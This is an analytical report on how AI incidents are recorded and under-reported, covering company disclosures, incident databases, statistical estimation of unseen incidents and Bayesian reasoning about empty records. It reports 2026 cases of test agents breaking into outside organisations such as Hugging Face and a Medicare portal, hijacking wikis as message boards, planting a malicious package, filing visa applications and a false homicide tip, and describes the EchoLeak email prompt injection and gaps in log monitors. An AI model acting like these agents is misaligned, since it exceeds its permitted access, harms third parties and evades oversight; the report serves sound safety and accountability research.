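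Public databases would depend less on journalists if companies published their own incidents. American securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to tell investors about material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important. To check how often companies disclose their incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had been involved in AI incidents. A language model assigned one of 24 risk types to each incident and each relevant passage in the filings, and its labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of both.

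For 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents, a company involved had made suitable filings both before and after the event. In half of these cases, no company involved had disclosed that type of risk at either point. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

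In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had disclosed the type of risk behind the first incident but disclosed nothing that matched the second, before or after it happened.

If anything, these figures overstate how much companies disclosed, because a general sentence about AI producing harmful content counted as a match. Disclosure has improved, however. The share of incidents whose risk type was never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Failing to disclose a risk does not necessarily break the law, since one bad chatbot answer may be terrible for the student who receives it but make no difference to Alphabet's investors.

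The study leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. It also starts from incidents already in a public database, so it cannot show how many incidents only the companies knew about. Later searches of company logs have begun to show this.

### What is missing from an entry

Even a recorded incident may be hard to learn from. Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator would need to explain why an AI agent caused harm: activity logs (all the agent's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning), documentation of the system and recent changes to it, and details of the tools it used. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor contain none of these, because journalists seldom have them.

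Their main example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an attacker could make Copilot reveal confidential data by sending an email containing hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. The public notices describe the attack but don't explain why Copilot followed the hidden instructions. Without the logs and the details of Microsoft's defences, an outsider cannot tell whether the fix dealt with the cause or only blocked that version of the attack.

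Logs also expire. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues found that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic let approved customers opt out of storage entirely. If a customer first notices a problem after two months, the evidence may be gone.

Records of the responses to incidents are just as incomplete. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to look for responses in 9,705 news articles, one for each database entry, and it found none in about 29% of them. Many of those companies may have fixed the problem without it being reported, since retraining a model usually doesn't make the news the way lawsuits, fines and apologies do.

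### Sudden harms and slow ones

News coverage also affects which harms are recorded. Mengesha and colleagues describe an incident that is very likely to enter a database, in which an American chatbot produces something shocking, the output spreads on social media, and the company apologises. They contrast it with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Each applicant sees only a refused loan, no single victim has the money to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone notices the pattern. Some contributors to the AI Incident Database use translation tools to find foreign cases, but that helps only if a local journalist has written about them.

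The largest study of incidents involving children shows the same tilt. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,331 cases of actual harm or credible risk of harm, 86% of them from the OECD monitor. Team members read each case and recorded one harm to the child, one wider harm and one main cause. They agreed reasonably well on the harms. The most common harms to children were to dignity and identity (475 cases), followed by psychological harms (409). The first group included 316 cases of sexualised depiction and 131 of sexual exploitation.

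These numbers do not show that sexualised images harm more children than emotional dependence on a chatbot does. Jiao and colleagues warn against this reading because dependence builds up in private and rarely produces an event to report.

The method hides some slow harms even when the press reports a case. A 14-year-old boy became attached to a Character.AI chatbot over several months before dying by suicide. Jiao and colleagues assigned each case only one harm to the child, so they counted this one as loss of life. His earlier dependence on the chatbot appears only in the separate tally of causes.

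Some of their categories contain no cases. One is desensitisation, in which repeated exposure dulls a child's reactions. It is hard to imagine a news story about a single instance of this. The "anxiety / distress" category is also empty, but that is less informative because they placed cases in a separate category for emotional distress.

### What a rising count can mean

Mengesha and colleagues also searched the OECD monitor for incidents involving chatbots and self-harm. They found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an almost tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, too few to establish a trend.

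Even a perfect count of incidents would not show whether chatbots were becoming more dangerous, because their use was growing quickly. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, the number of conversations that went badly grew by about two-thirds, while their share of the total fell from 60% to about 33%.

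These estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots, and OpenAI measured bad responses on deliberately difficult conversations, so the true shares were probably lower. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, they assigned a 59% probability to use rising while harm per use fell, 10% to both rising, and 32% to no clear verdict. The result is still a reason not to treat growth in news-based entries as a measure of growth in harm. In the same two years, those entries multiplied, while estimated harm grew moderately and each conversation probably became safer.

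Growing press interest can also raise a count. Once a few families have sued over chatbots and suicide, reporters follow up cases they might once have ignored. When press interest fades, the count can fall even if people are no safer.

### Which harms have entries

The table shows which kinds of harm the records contained in late 2026. Its figures come from samples with different scopes, so each can be interpreted only relative to its own total. The last two rows have no entries. A disaster would almost certainly have been noticed, but desensitisation is almost impossible to report. The last row is limited to general-purpose models because the databases also cover other software. The AI Incident Database, for example, lists the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people after an automated flight-control system repeatedly pushed the aircraft's noses down.

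| Kind of harm | Entries | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| False output, unreliable systems and security flaws | Many | 796 of 1,901 incidents (Allmendinger and colleagues) |
| Sexualised depiction or sexual exploitation of children | Many | 447 of 1,331 child-related incidents (Jiao and colleagues) |
| Discrimination and toxic content that harm groups or society | Many | 203 of 1,901 incidents (Allmendinger and colleagues) |
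| Disinformation, surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem and concentration of power | Some | 169 of 1,901 incidents (Allmendinger and colleagues) |
| Self-harm by children | Some | 69 of 1,331 child-related incidents (Jiao and colleagues) |
| Loss of control over AI agents, including break-ins | Some | Dozens that companies disclosed in 2026 (Lost Coast Outpost) |
| Financial or property harm to children | Few | 9 of 1,331 child-related incidents (Jiao and colleagues) |
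| Desensitisation of children | None | 0 of 1,331 child-related incidents (Jiao and colleagues) |
| A disaster, in the OECD's sense, caused by a general-purpose model | None | No known case |

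## How many incidents go unnoticed?

Many of the loss-of-control incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 were already months old. Developers found them by going back through the logs of their own tests. Those searches provide a rare check on how complete the public record had been, but only for one kind of event, in which an AI agent gets into or tampers with the systems of an organisation that had no part in the test.

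### The breach at Hugging Face

In a technical report on the breach, OpenAI dates the start of the problem to May 2026, when agents in training began leaving one another messages on an internal server. Late that month an internal team saw an agent doing this and saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test and found that the agents were exchanging messages, but advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity took the server down. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the server. They rebuilt it and let the tests resume on 7 July.

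The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's security team caught the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. After another internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. The two companies had been investigating the same incident separately. OpenAI (2026) announced its part on 21 July, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

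Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the May sighting and the June alert. Whether or not they were useful warnings, they complicate the idea of a detection probability, because people at OpenAI saw parts of the problem for weeks, but an engineer's observation helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message exchange or grasp its significance in early July.

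### Anthropic searches its own logs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs (each a single attempt by a model at one task) in which a model could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three incidents in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. The incidents involved six runs, four of which attacked the same target. The earliest incident dated from April.

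Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, the agent had put a malicious package in a public software library, and the library's automatic defences removed it within an hour. But the removal did not show that an AI model had written the package, and Anthropic had to tell the library's managers.

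The search took about a day, but Anthropic had held the evidence for roughly three months without anyone reading it closely enough to see what had happened.

The July search also missed an incident of the kind it was looking for. In August, staff were gathering transcripts (complete logs of what a model read, wrote and did) to share with METR when they found a batch that the original review should have included. Anthropic says it had used an AI agent to pick out the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The overlooked batch contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

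Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from its hacking tests, many other evaluations and its training runs. Software scanned all of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

Even after an incident is found, its classification by cause may have to change. In July, Anthropic attributed the break-ins mainly to an operational fault. The tests had internet access by mistake, and the models took real companies for part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had read the transcripts more closely and concluded that the models had also interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

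### Other developers and testers

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one outside company, Irregular, which also tested models for other developers. Willison (2026) tracks the disclosures in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during an Irregular test. The Information, a technology news site, was the first to report the incident. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* noted that Meta had not released a full incident report. OpenAI described a similar case involving Irregular in early August.

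Google took longer to disclose that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also in a test by Irregular. Google knew by July but disclosed the break-ins on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. It said it had not thought them worth announcing because the model had not harmed the companies and had stopped each time it identified its target as real.

Between 25 and 28 July, in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 test attempts. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. It reported that the agents' attempts failed and that, to the best of its knowledge, they caused no real-world harm, so by the OECD's definition they were hazards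 rather than incidents.

OpenAI's count grew as its review went on. On 28 July, the company mentioned "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's accounts on outside services. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reported that on 16 September the company disclosed six more incidents and started a new internal process for reporting safety problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity". OpenAI's description covers unintended uses of internet access as well as break-ins, and some of the organisations may have received little more than unwanted traffic. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI was reviewing about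 50 petabytes of material, which could take months.

One of the organisations was Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that somebody had asked to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. OpenAI's security team had written up the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The government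 had made the breach public by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported it.

Outsiders found some cases before OpenAI disclosed them. On 4 September, four researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over little-used public wikis and turned them into message boards. One was the German site DSEwiki, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the case within days. Three of the four researchers then reported a May attack on RubyGems, a public software library. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites and found edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries.

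| Case (all 2026) | Happened | Discovered | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August, by Anthropic | Early September |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April onwards | 24 July, by Anthropic | 30 July |
| Google (three companies) | May | By July, by Google | 18 September |
| OpenAI and public wikis | From 11 May | By 4 September, by outside researchers | 4 September |
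| OpenAI and Wikimedia | From 12 May | By early October, by Wikimedia | Early October |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | May | By mid-September, by outside researchers | Mid-September |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August, by OpenAI | By 24 September |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; 20 July, by OpenAI | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | Date not given | By 5 August |
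| OpenAI model at Irregular | Date not given | Date not given | 4 August |
| Meta | Date not given | Date not given | 5 August |

When OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, Hugging Face's chief executive called the breach "possibly the first of its kind". At least eight earlier cases from the same year have since come to light: one in January, at least one in April, Google's three, the wikis and RubyGems in May, and Medicare in June. None was on the scale of the Hugging Face breach, so he may still have been right in a narrower sense. But on 30 June, the public record listed none of the eight as the work of an AI developer's agents.

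### Where the chain broke

An incident may be missing from the records because it went unnoticed or unreported, and the 2026 cases include both. Nobody at Anthropic, at Irregular or at the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed any of Anthropic's four incidents before 23 July. Google knew about its case for around two months but did not report it because it had decided that the public did not need to know.

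OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach and another 29 to tell the agency, and the public heard up to two weeks after that. A reporting law, however strict, would not have shortened the delay before discovery, because a company cannot report what it has not found.

Victims did not reliably notice intrusions. Hugging Face detected the one in its systems, but it is a technology company with its own security team, and the agents had been active there for days. The organisations that noticed nothing had smaller intrusions, as one would expect if large events are easier to notice, though the sample is far too small to quantify the difference.

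Late discovery also distorts the dates in public databases. The OECD monitor's entry for the first three Anthropic incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), is dated 30 July, the day of disclosure. A chart of such entries would show a sudden rise in break-ins from late July, but much of that rise came from increased searching for incidents.

How closely people look matters as much as how many logs they keep. The UK institute found about one unsanctioned action for every six attempts, while Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. These rates can't be compared as measures of danger, because the institute counted a broader class of behaviour, used only two hacking challenges and allowed internet access in every attempt. The difference does suggest that a large number of runs can be a poor guide to exposure,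 since a run in which the model could not have reached anyone outside is no evidence of how often it would attack them.

Detection should now be better. Anthropic has added monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and found that they reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. It also tested a slower monitor, which reads logs after the event, and found that it would have flagged two of the first three incidents but probably missed the other, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. If records show more incidents in 2027, better monitoring could account for some or all of the increase.

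### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists can estimate the size of an animal population without seeing every animal, and the same method works for incidents. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, put them back and later take a second catch. If half the marked fish turn up again, the second catch probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

For incidents, two searches take the place of the two catches. Suppose the first finds n<sub>1</sub> incidents, the second finds n<sub>2</sub>, and m incidents appear in both. The second search has then found a share m/n<sub>1</sub> of the incidents already known from the first. If it finds unknown incidents at the same rate, n<sub>2</sub> is that share of the total, N. Dividing n<sub>2</sub> by m/n<sub>1</sub> gives the Lincoln–Petersen formula:

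**N = n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub> / m**

Say two reviewers read the same logs. One finds 20 incidents and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 20, so the second reviewer's 15 are probably about half of all the incidents, which gives an estimated total of 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they found 25 different incidents, which leaves an estimated five that neither found.

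The formula assumes that the set of incidents stays the same between searches and that people can tell when both searches have found the same incident. The second condition can be hard to meet. OpenAI and Hugging Face recognised their common incident only because they compared stolen credentials. The most important assumption is that the searches are independent, meaning that an incident found by the first is no more likely than any other to be found by the second.

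If both searches tend to find the same easy cases, the estimate will be too low. Suppose the logs in the example contain another 60 incidents that left no web address, and both reviewers search by web address. They will still find 20 and 15 incidents, with 10 in common, so the formula will still give 30 when the true total is 90.

The formula gives an unreliable estimate for Anthropic's two searches. The July search found three incidents and the later sweep found four, including those three, so the formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that none remain to be found. But both searches looked for runs that had reached the internet, and both relied on AI models to find or read transcripts, so an incident that one search missed for either reason could easily escape the other. Anthropic also knew about all four incidents before it began the sweep, so finding them again was more a test of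 whether the sweep could detect known incidents than a new sample. Because Anthropic reported only cases of similar or worse severity, the sweep's total leaves out anything milder.

The formula still works when one search has gaps, as long as the other is equally likely to find every incident, so the batch that the July search overlooked does not by itself spoil the estimate. Pairing the July search with the August scan that found the fourth incident would not fix the estimate. The two covered different transcripts, so no incident could appear in both, and the formula would divide by zero.

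A second search would be better if the people doing it used different evidence. The researchers who found the wiki and RubyGems cases worked outside OpenAI, and Wikimedia examined its own sites. If OpenAI published a dated list of the organisations it had notified, researchers could count how many of the outsiders' finds were already on it. The resulting estimate of the total number of incidents would probably still be too low, because noisy agents are easier for both OpenAI and outsiders to spot. With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between them and correct for it.

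An outside reviewer doesn't guarantee independence either. METR (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. Even a careful investigation of that period could not have found the Medicare breach of 19 June or the attacks in May. Anthropic's agreement with METR includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which makes it a more promising source for estimating how many incidents go unnoticed.

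### What hospitals miss

Medicine has compared voluntary reports with thorough searches for much longer. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen et al., 2011) compared three methods of detecting adverse events, meaning harms caused by medical care, among 795 patients at three American hospitals. Trained reviewers found 354 adverse events by searching patients' charts for clues that something had gone wrong, such as an order for an antidote, and then reading further. A method based on billing codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four.

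Chart review resembles what Anthropic did in July, because the hospitals already had the evidence and needed someone to read it. A nearly empty record would have misled a manager who relied on voluntary reports, which captured about one event for every 90 that the reviewers found. The figures don't show how many of the unreported events staff had noticed, so they measure the probability of noticing an event multiplied by the probability of reporting it. Many of the harms were also temporary, and a nurse might reasonably have thought them not worth reporting.

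Adverse drug reactions are also under-reported. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reactions reported to drug-safety systems with the number that had occurred. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. In 19 studies of particular drugs and the serious reactions they cause, the median was still 85%.

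These figures do not give a reliable multiplier for AI incidents. A reporting rate of 6% implies multiplying every count by about 17, but the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98% unreported, which implies multipliers from about 6 to 50, even within one field that has studied the problem for decades. At airports, about 91% of wildlife strikes reach the regulator's systems, so the multiplier would be barely above one. AI break-ins differ from both. A developer can search all the logs it has kept within a few days, which no hospital can do with its charts, but until July 2026 no person was in a position to see what the agent was doing, as a doctor or pilot would be. Medicine does show that professionals who have a reporting system and a duty of care can still leave nearly all harms out of the record.

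### What the wide sweep can rule out

Anthropic's sweep is too weak to give a good estimate of the exact number of unseen incidents, but it is still informative, because a search does not have to be very good to find at least one incident if there are many.

Suppose the 481 million transcripts contained ten more break-ins as severe as the known four, and the sweep had an independent 50% chance of catching each one. It would miss all ten about once in a thousand times (0.5<sup>10</sup>), but it would miss a single extra break-in half the time. The result is therefore decent evidence against many hidden break-ins of this severity, but weak evidence against one or two. The calculation fails if the ten have something in common that hides them, such as leaving no address for the first stage to pick up.

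The sweep found all four known cases again, which is weak evidence that it catches at least half of such incidents. A sweep that caught only half would still find all four one time in sixteen, and more often if its designers had those cases in mind.

All of this applies only to events that happened in the logs Anthropic searched, left signs of internet access and were as serious as a break-in. For those events, the lack of further findings is far stronger evidence than the lack of reports was before July, when hardly anyone was looking. It is little evidence about whether a model gave a customer dangerous medical advice or deepened someone's dependence on it, because Anthropic was not looking for such harms. It also doesn't cover tests that others ran on Anthropic's models, such as the UK institute's case, which the company explicitly left out of its assessment.

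In September, Anthropic had ruled out other cases only if they were at least as bad as the four it knew of. In October, it disclosed that its agents had interfered with government websites during tests (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*). The agents had submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August, and had sent Philadelphia authorities a false report of a homicide, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had not processed any of the applications. These events are consistent with Anthropic's September statement if it ranks them below a successful break-in.

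## When is a lack of reports evidence of safety?

People who worry about AI often answer the argument from a clean record by saying that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which is false if taken literally. If finding footprints in a flower bed would make a householder more confident that a burglar had been there, finding none should make them a little less confident. Econlib reproduces a short proof by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk. The householder's confidence before looking is a weighted average of what it would be after finding footprints and after finding none. Since footprints would raise it above that average, a lack of footprints has to lower it. The drop may be tiny, though, because a burglar could have come up a concrete path and left no prints.

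In medicine, the slogan is a warning against concluding that two treatments are equally effective because a trial found no significant difference between them. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but studied only 100, which left a 5% chance of a statistically significant result even if one treatment was better by a worthwhile margin. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

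By the usual convention, a trial of two equally good treatments has a 95% chance of finding no significant difference. This trial had the same chance of finding none if the treatments differed by the stated margin. Its "negative" result was therefore no evidence about whether the treatments were equally good or differed by that margin.

### The likelihood ratio of an empty record

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general formula. Suppose an AI system is either *safe* or *dangerous*, and let *empty* mean that its incident record contains no reports. Then:

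**P(safe | empty) / P(dangerous | empty) = [P(safe) / P(dangerous)] × [P(empty | safe) / P(empty | dangerous)]**

P(safe | empty) is the probability that the system is safe, given an empty record. The left-hand side is the odds of safety after seeing the record, and P(safe) / P(dangerous) is the odds beforehand. The remaining fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, is how much more probable an empty record is if the system is safe than if it is dangerous.

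Suppose that a safe system never causes the kind of incident in question and that nobody files false reports. A safe system's record is then certain to be empty. If r is the probability that a dangerous system would have produced at least one report by now, its record has a 1 − r chance of being empty, so:

**likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − r)**

When r is 95%, the ratio is 20 and the empty record is good evidence of safety. When r is 50%, the ratio is 2. When r is zero, the ratio is 1 and the record is worthless. An empty record therefore favours safety only so far as a dangerous system would probably have produced a report by now. (False reports make no difference if they are equally likely for both kinds of system, because they cancel out.)

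Exposure, incident rate, detection probability and reporting probability determine r. Their product is μ, the average number of reports for a dangerous system. If incidents happen independently, the chance of no reports from such a system is e<sup>−μ</sup> and the likelihood ratio is e<sup>μ</sup>.

*Missing data as data* gives the example of a survey in which a city's residents report no burglaries. This is more reassuring if 99% of residents answered than if 10% did. If ten households had been burgled, a random survey of 10% of households would miss all ten about 35% of the time, while a survey of 99% would almost never miss them all.

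Some philosophers of science think this approach is incomplete. Matthew Brewer points out in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that researchers who study the distant past reason from missing evidence even when they had little hope of finding any. Brewer thinks they are right to, because it leads them to related assumptions that they can investigate. The formula partly allows for this practice, since it has no threshold below which missing evidence counts for nothing. But Brewer's point also applies to incident records, where the assumption that most needs investigating is that someone was looking for harms.

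### A blackout and a hidden flaw

Suppose a dangerous model would black out a large city once a year on average. Everyone would notice a blackout, and suppose investigators would always trace it to the model. Three years pass without one. A dangerous model would have caused three on average, so the chance that it would cause none is e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%, and the likelihood ratio is about 20 in favor of safety. Someone who started at even odds should now put the probability of danger at about 5%.

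The result depends on what "dangerous" means. If a dangerous model would cause one blackout a century, the expected number over three years is 0.03. The ratio is then only 1.03, even with perfect detection, because a dangerous model would probably not have caused a blackout yet.

If the dangerous model would instead slip a security flaw into a customer's software once a year, and people notice 5% of these flaws and report every one they notice, the expected number of reports over three years is 0.15. The record would stay empty 86% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.16. Someone who started at even odds should now think there is a 46% chance that the model is dangerous. An empty record would be as strong evidence of safety as it is with three blackouts only if the dangerous model would have inserted 60 flaws.

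Even that calculation assumes that each flaw has a separate 5% chance of discovery. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the company has a monitor that catches everything and a 95% chance that it has no monitor. With 60 flaws, the average number of reports is still three, but the record now stays empty about 95% of the time. It would be just as likely to stay empty with sixty million flaws, so the ratio can never rise above about 1.05. This is closer to the situation before July 2026, when nobody had closely read the logs that contained the evidence of Anthropic's break-ins.

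| If the model is dangerous | Average reports | Chance of an empty record | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blackouts expected, all noticed | 3 | 5% | 20 | 5% |
| 0.03 blackouts expected, all noticed | 0.03 | 97% | 1.03 | 49% |
| 3 flaws expected, each with a 5% chance of discovery | 0.15 | 86% | 1.16 | 46% |
| 60 flaws expected, each with a 5% chance of discovery | 3 | 5% | 20 | 5% |
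| 60 flaws expected, with a 5% chance that anyone is looking | 3 | 95% | 1.05 | 49% |

Two people can agree on how strongly the record favors safety and still disagree about whether to worry, because they started with different estimates of the danger. With a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of safety, a 1% initial probability of danger would fall to 0.05%, while a 90% initial probability would fall only to 31%.

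### The argument, premise by premise

The argument from a clean record has five premises:

1. People have used general-purpose AI a great deal.
2. If it were dangerous, that much use would probably have caused a catastrophe by now.
3. If a catastrophe had happened, somebody would have recorded it.
4. Nobody has recorded one.
5. Future systems and uses will resemble past ones in the ways that matter.

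Premises 1 to 4 are about safety so far, and premise 5 extends the conclusion to the future. For harms as large as a disaster by the OECD's definition, critics have little reason to dispute premises 1, 3 and 4. They dispute premise 5 because the models keep changing, and premise 2 because a dangerous system might not have caused its worst harm yet.

Few serious writers argue that an absence of recorded harms is enough to show that AI is safe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among those who come closest. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Their case rests on the claim that a system has to prove reliable in less critical work before an organisation lets it make consequential decisions, not on an absence of recorded harms. They give the example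 of a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took this too literally, it might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

This argument supports premise 2. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, dangerous tendencies show up early in small and visible failures, so a system that has worked for years without such failures is probably safe. Self-driving cars fit this pattern. They took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast each round of trials could grow. Waymo had the best safety outcomes and pulled ahead, while Cruise, which expanded more aggressively, lost its licence.

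A car crash is easy to see and easy to blame on the car. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still disagree about the harm done by the software that chooses what people see. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. They also criticise the AI Incident Database for relying on news reports, which are selective. By their account, an empty database would be poor evidence that the uses resembling social media are safe.

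Early trials can also miss problems. For example, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors already suspected.

The Hugging Face breach is a harder test of the paperclip example. OpenAI's staff saw early signs of trouble and let the test continue, and even after the agents took a server down, the tests resumed within days. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the agents were still in testing, that the damage was limited, and that several developers have since searched their logs. This is roughly how developers are supposed to learn from small failures. It is less reassuring that Hugging Face found the breach before OpenAI did.

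AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the argument's basic premise that advanced AI will spread slowly. If companies give a model important work within months of its release, they skip much of the low-stakes trial period that was supposed to expose its faults.

#### Warnings that did not come true

Another argument for optimism is that past warnings seem not to have come true. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator far weaker than today's models, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published the full model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers continued training, and no catastrophe followed.

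How much this counts against the people who gave the warnings depends on what they predicted. The 2023 letter did not forecast a catastrophe by any particular date. Suppose one forecaster had given a 10% chance of catastrophe within three years and another had given 1%. Three years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 90% under the first forecast and 99% under the second. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, which is very weak evidence against the first forecast. The same three years would be strong evidence against a forecast of 95%, and it is reasonable to trust someone who made that forecast less next time.

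#### The case for gradual release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages of increasing size and later drew a policy from that experience. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), it argued that deploying successively more powerful systems gives people and institutions time to adapt and lets developers learn from experience while the stakes are still fairly low.

The argument for staged release is better than the appeal to a past lack of reports, because staged release can make a future lack of reports more informative. If a company releases a model to a thousand testers, watches them closely and finds nothing, it has raised r for any harm that a thousand people could reveal. But it learns little about harms that appear only with a billion users, years of use or a more capable model. A staged release is also only as informative as the monitoring at each stage. OpenAI's search for misuse of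 GPT-2 could not have found a spammer who didn't disclose which software they used.

### What the critics say

The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe is partly a dispute about who has to prove what. Altman and Bland raised the same problem in medicine. Doctors usually refuse a new treatment until somebody shows that it works, so a lack of evidence is a reason to do nothing. But when something may be harming the public, Altman and Bland argue, people should question whether a lack of evidence justifies inaction. AI exposes many people to possible serious harm, and they say looking for evidence matters more in such cases.

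The best argument for waiting is that acting can also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting who can build powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society more fragile. They also argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. A government that restricts people's freedom because of such estimates is relying on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection applies most strongly to the starting odds in Bayes' theorem, and less to the likelihood ratio, because people can sometimes measure how often an incident would become known.

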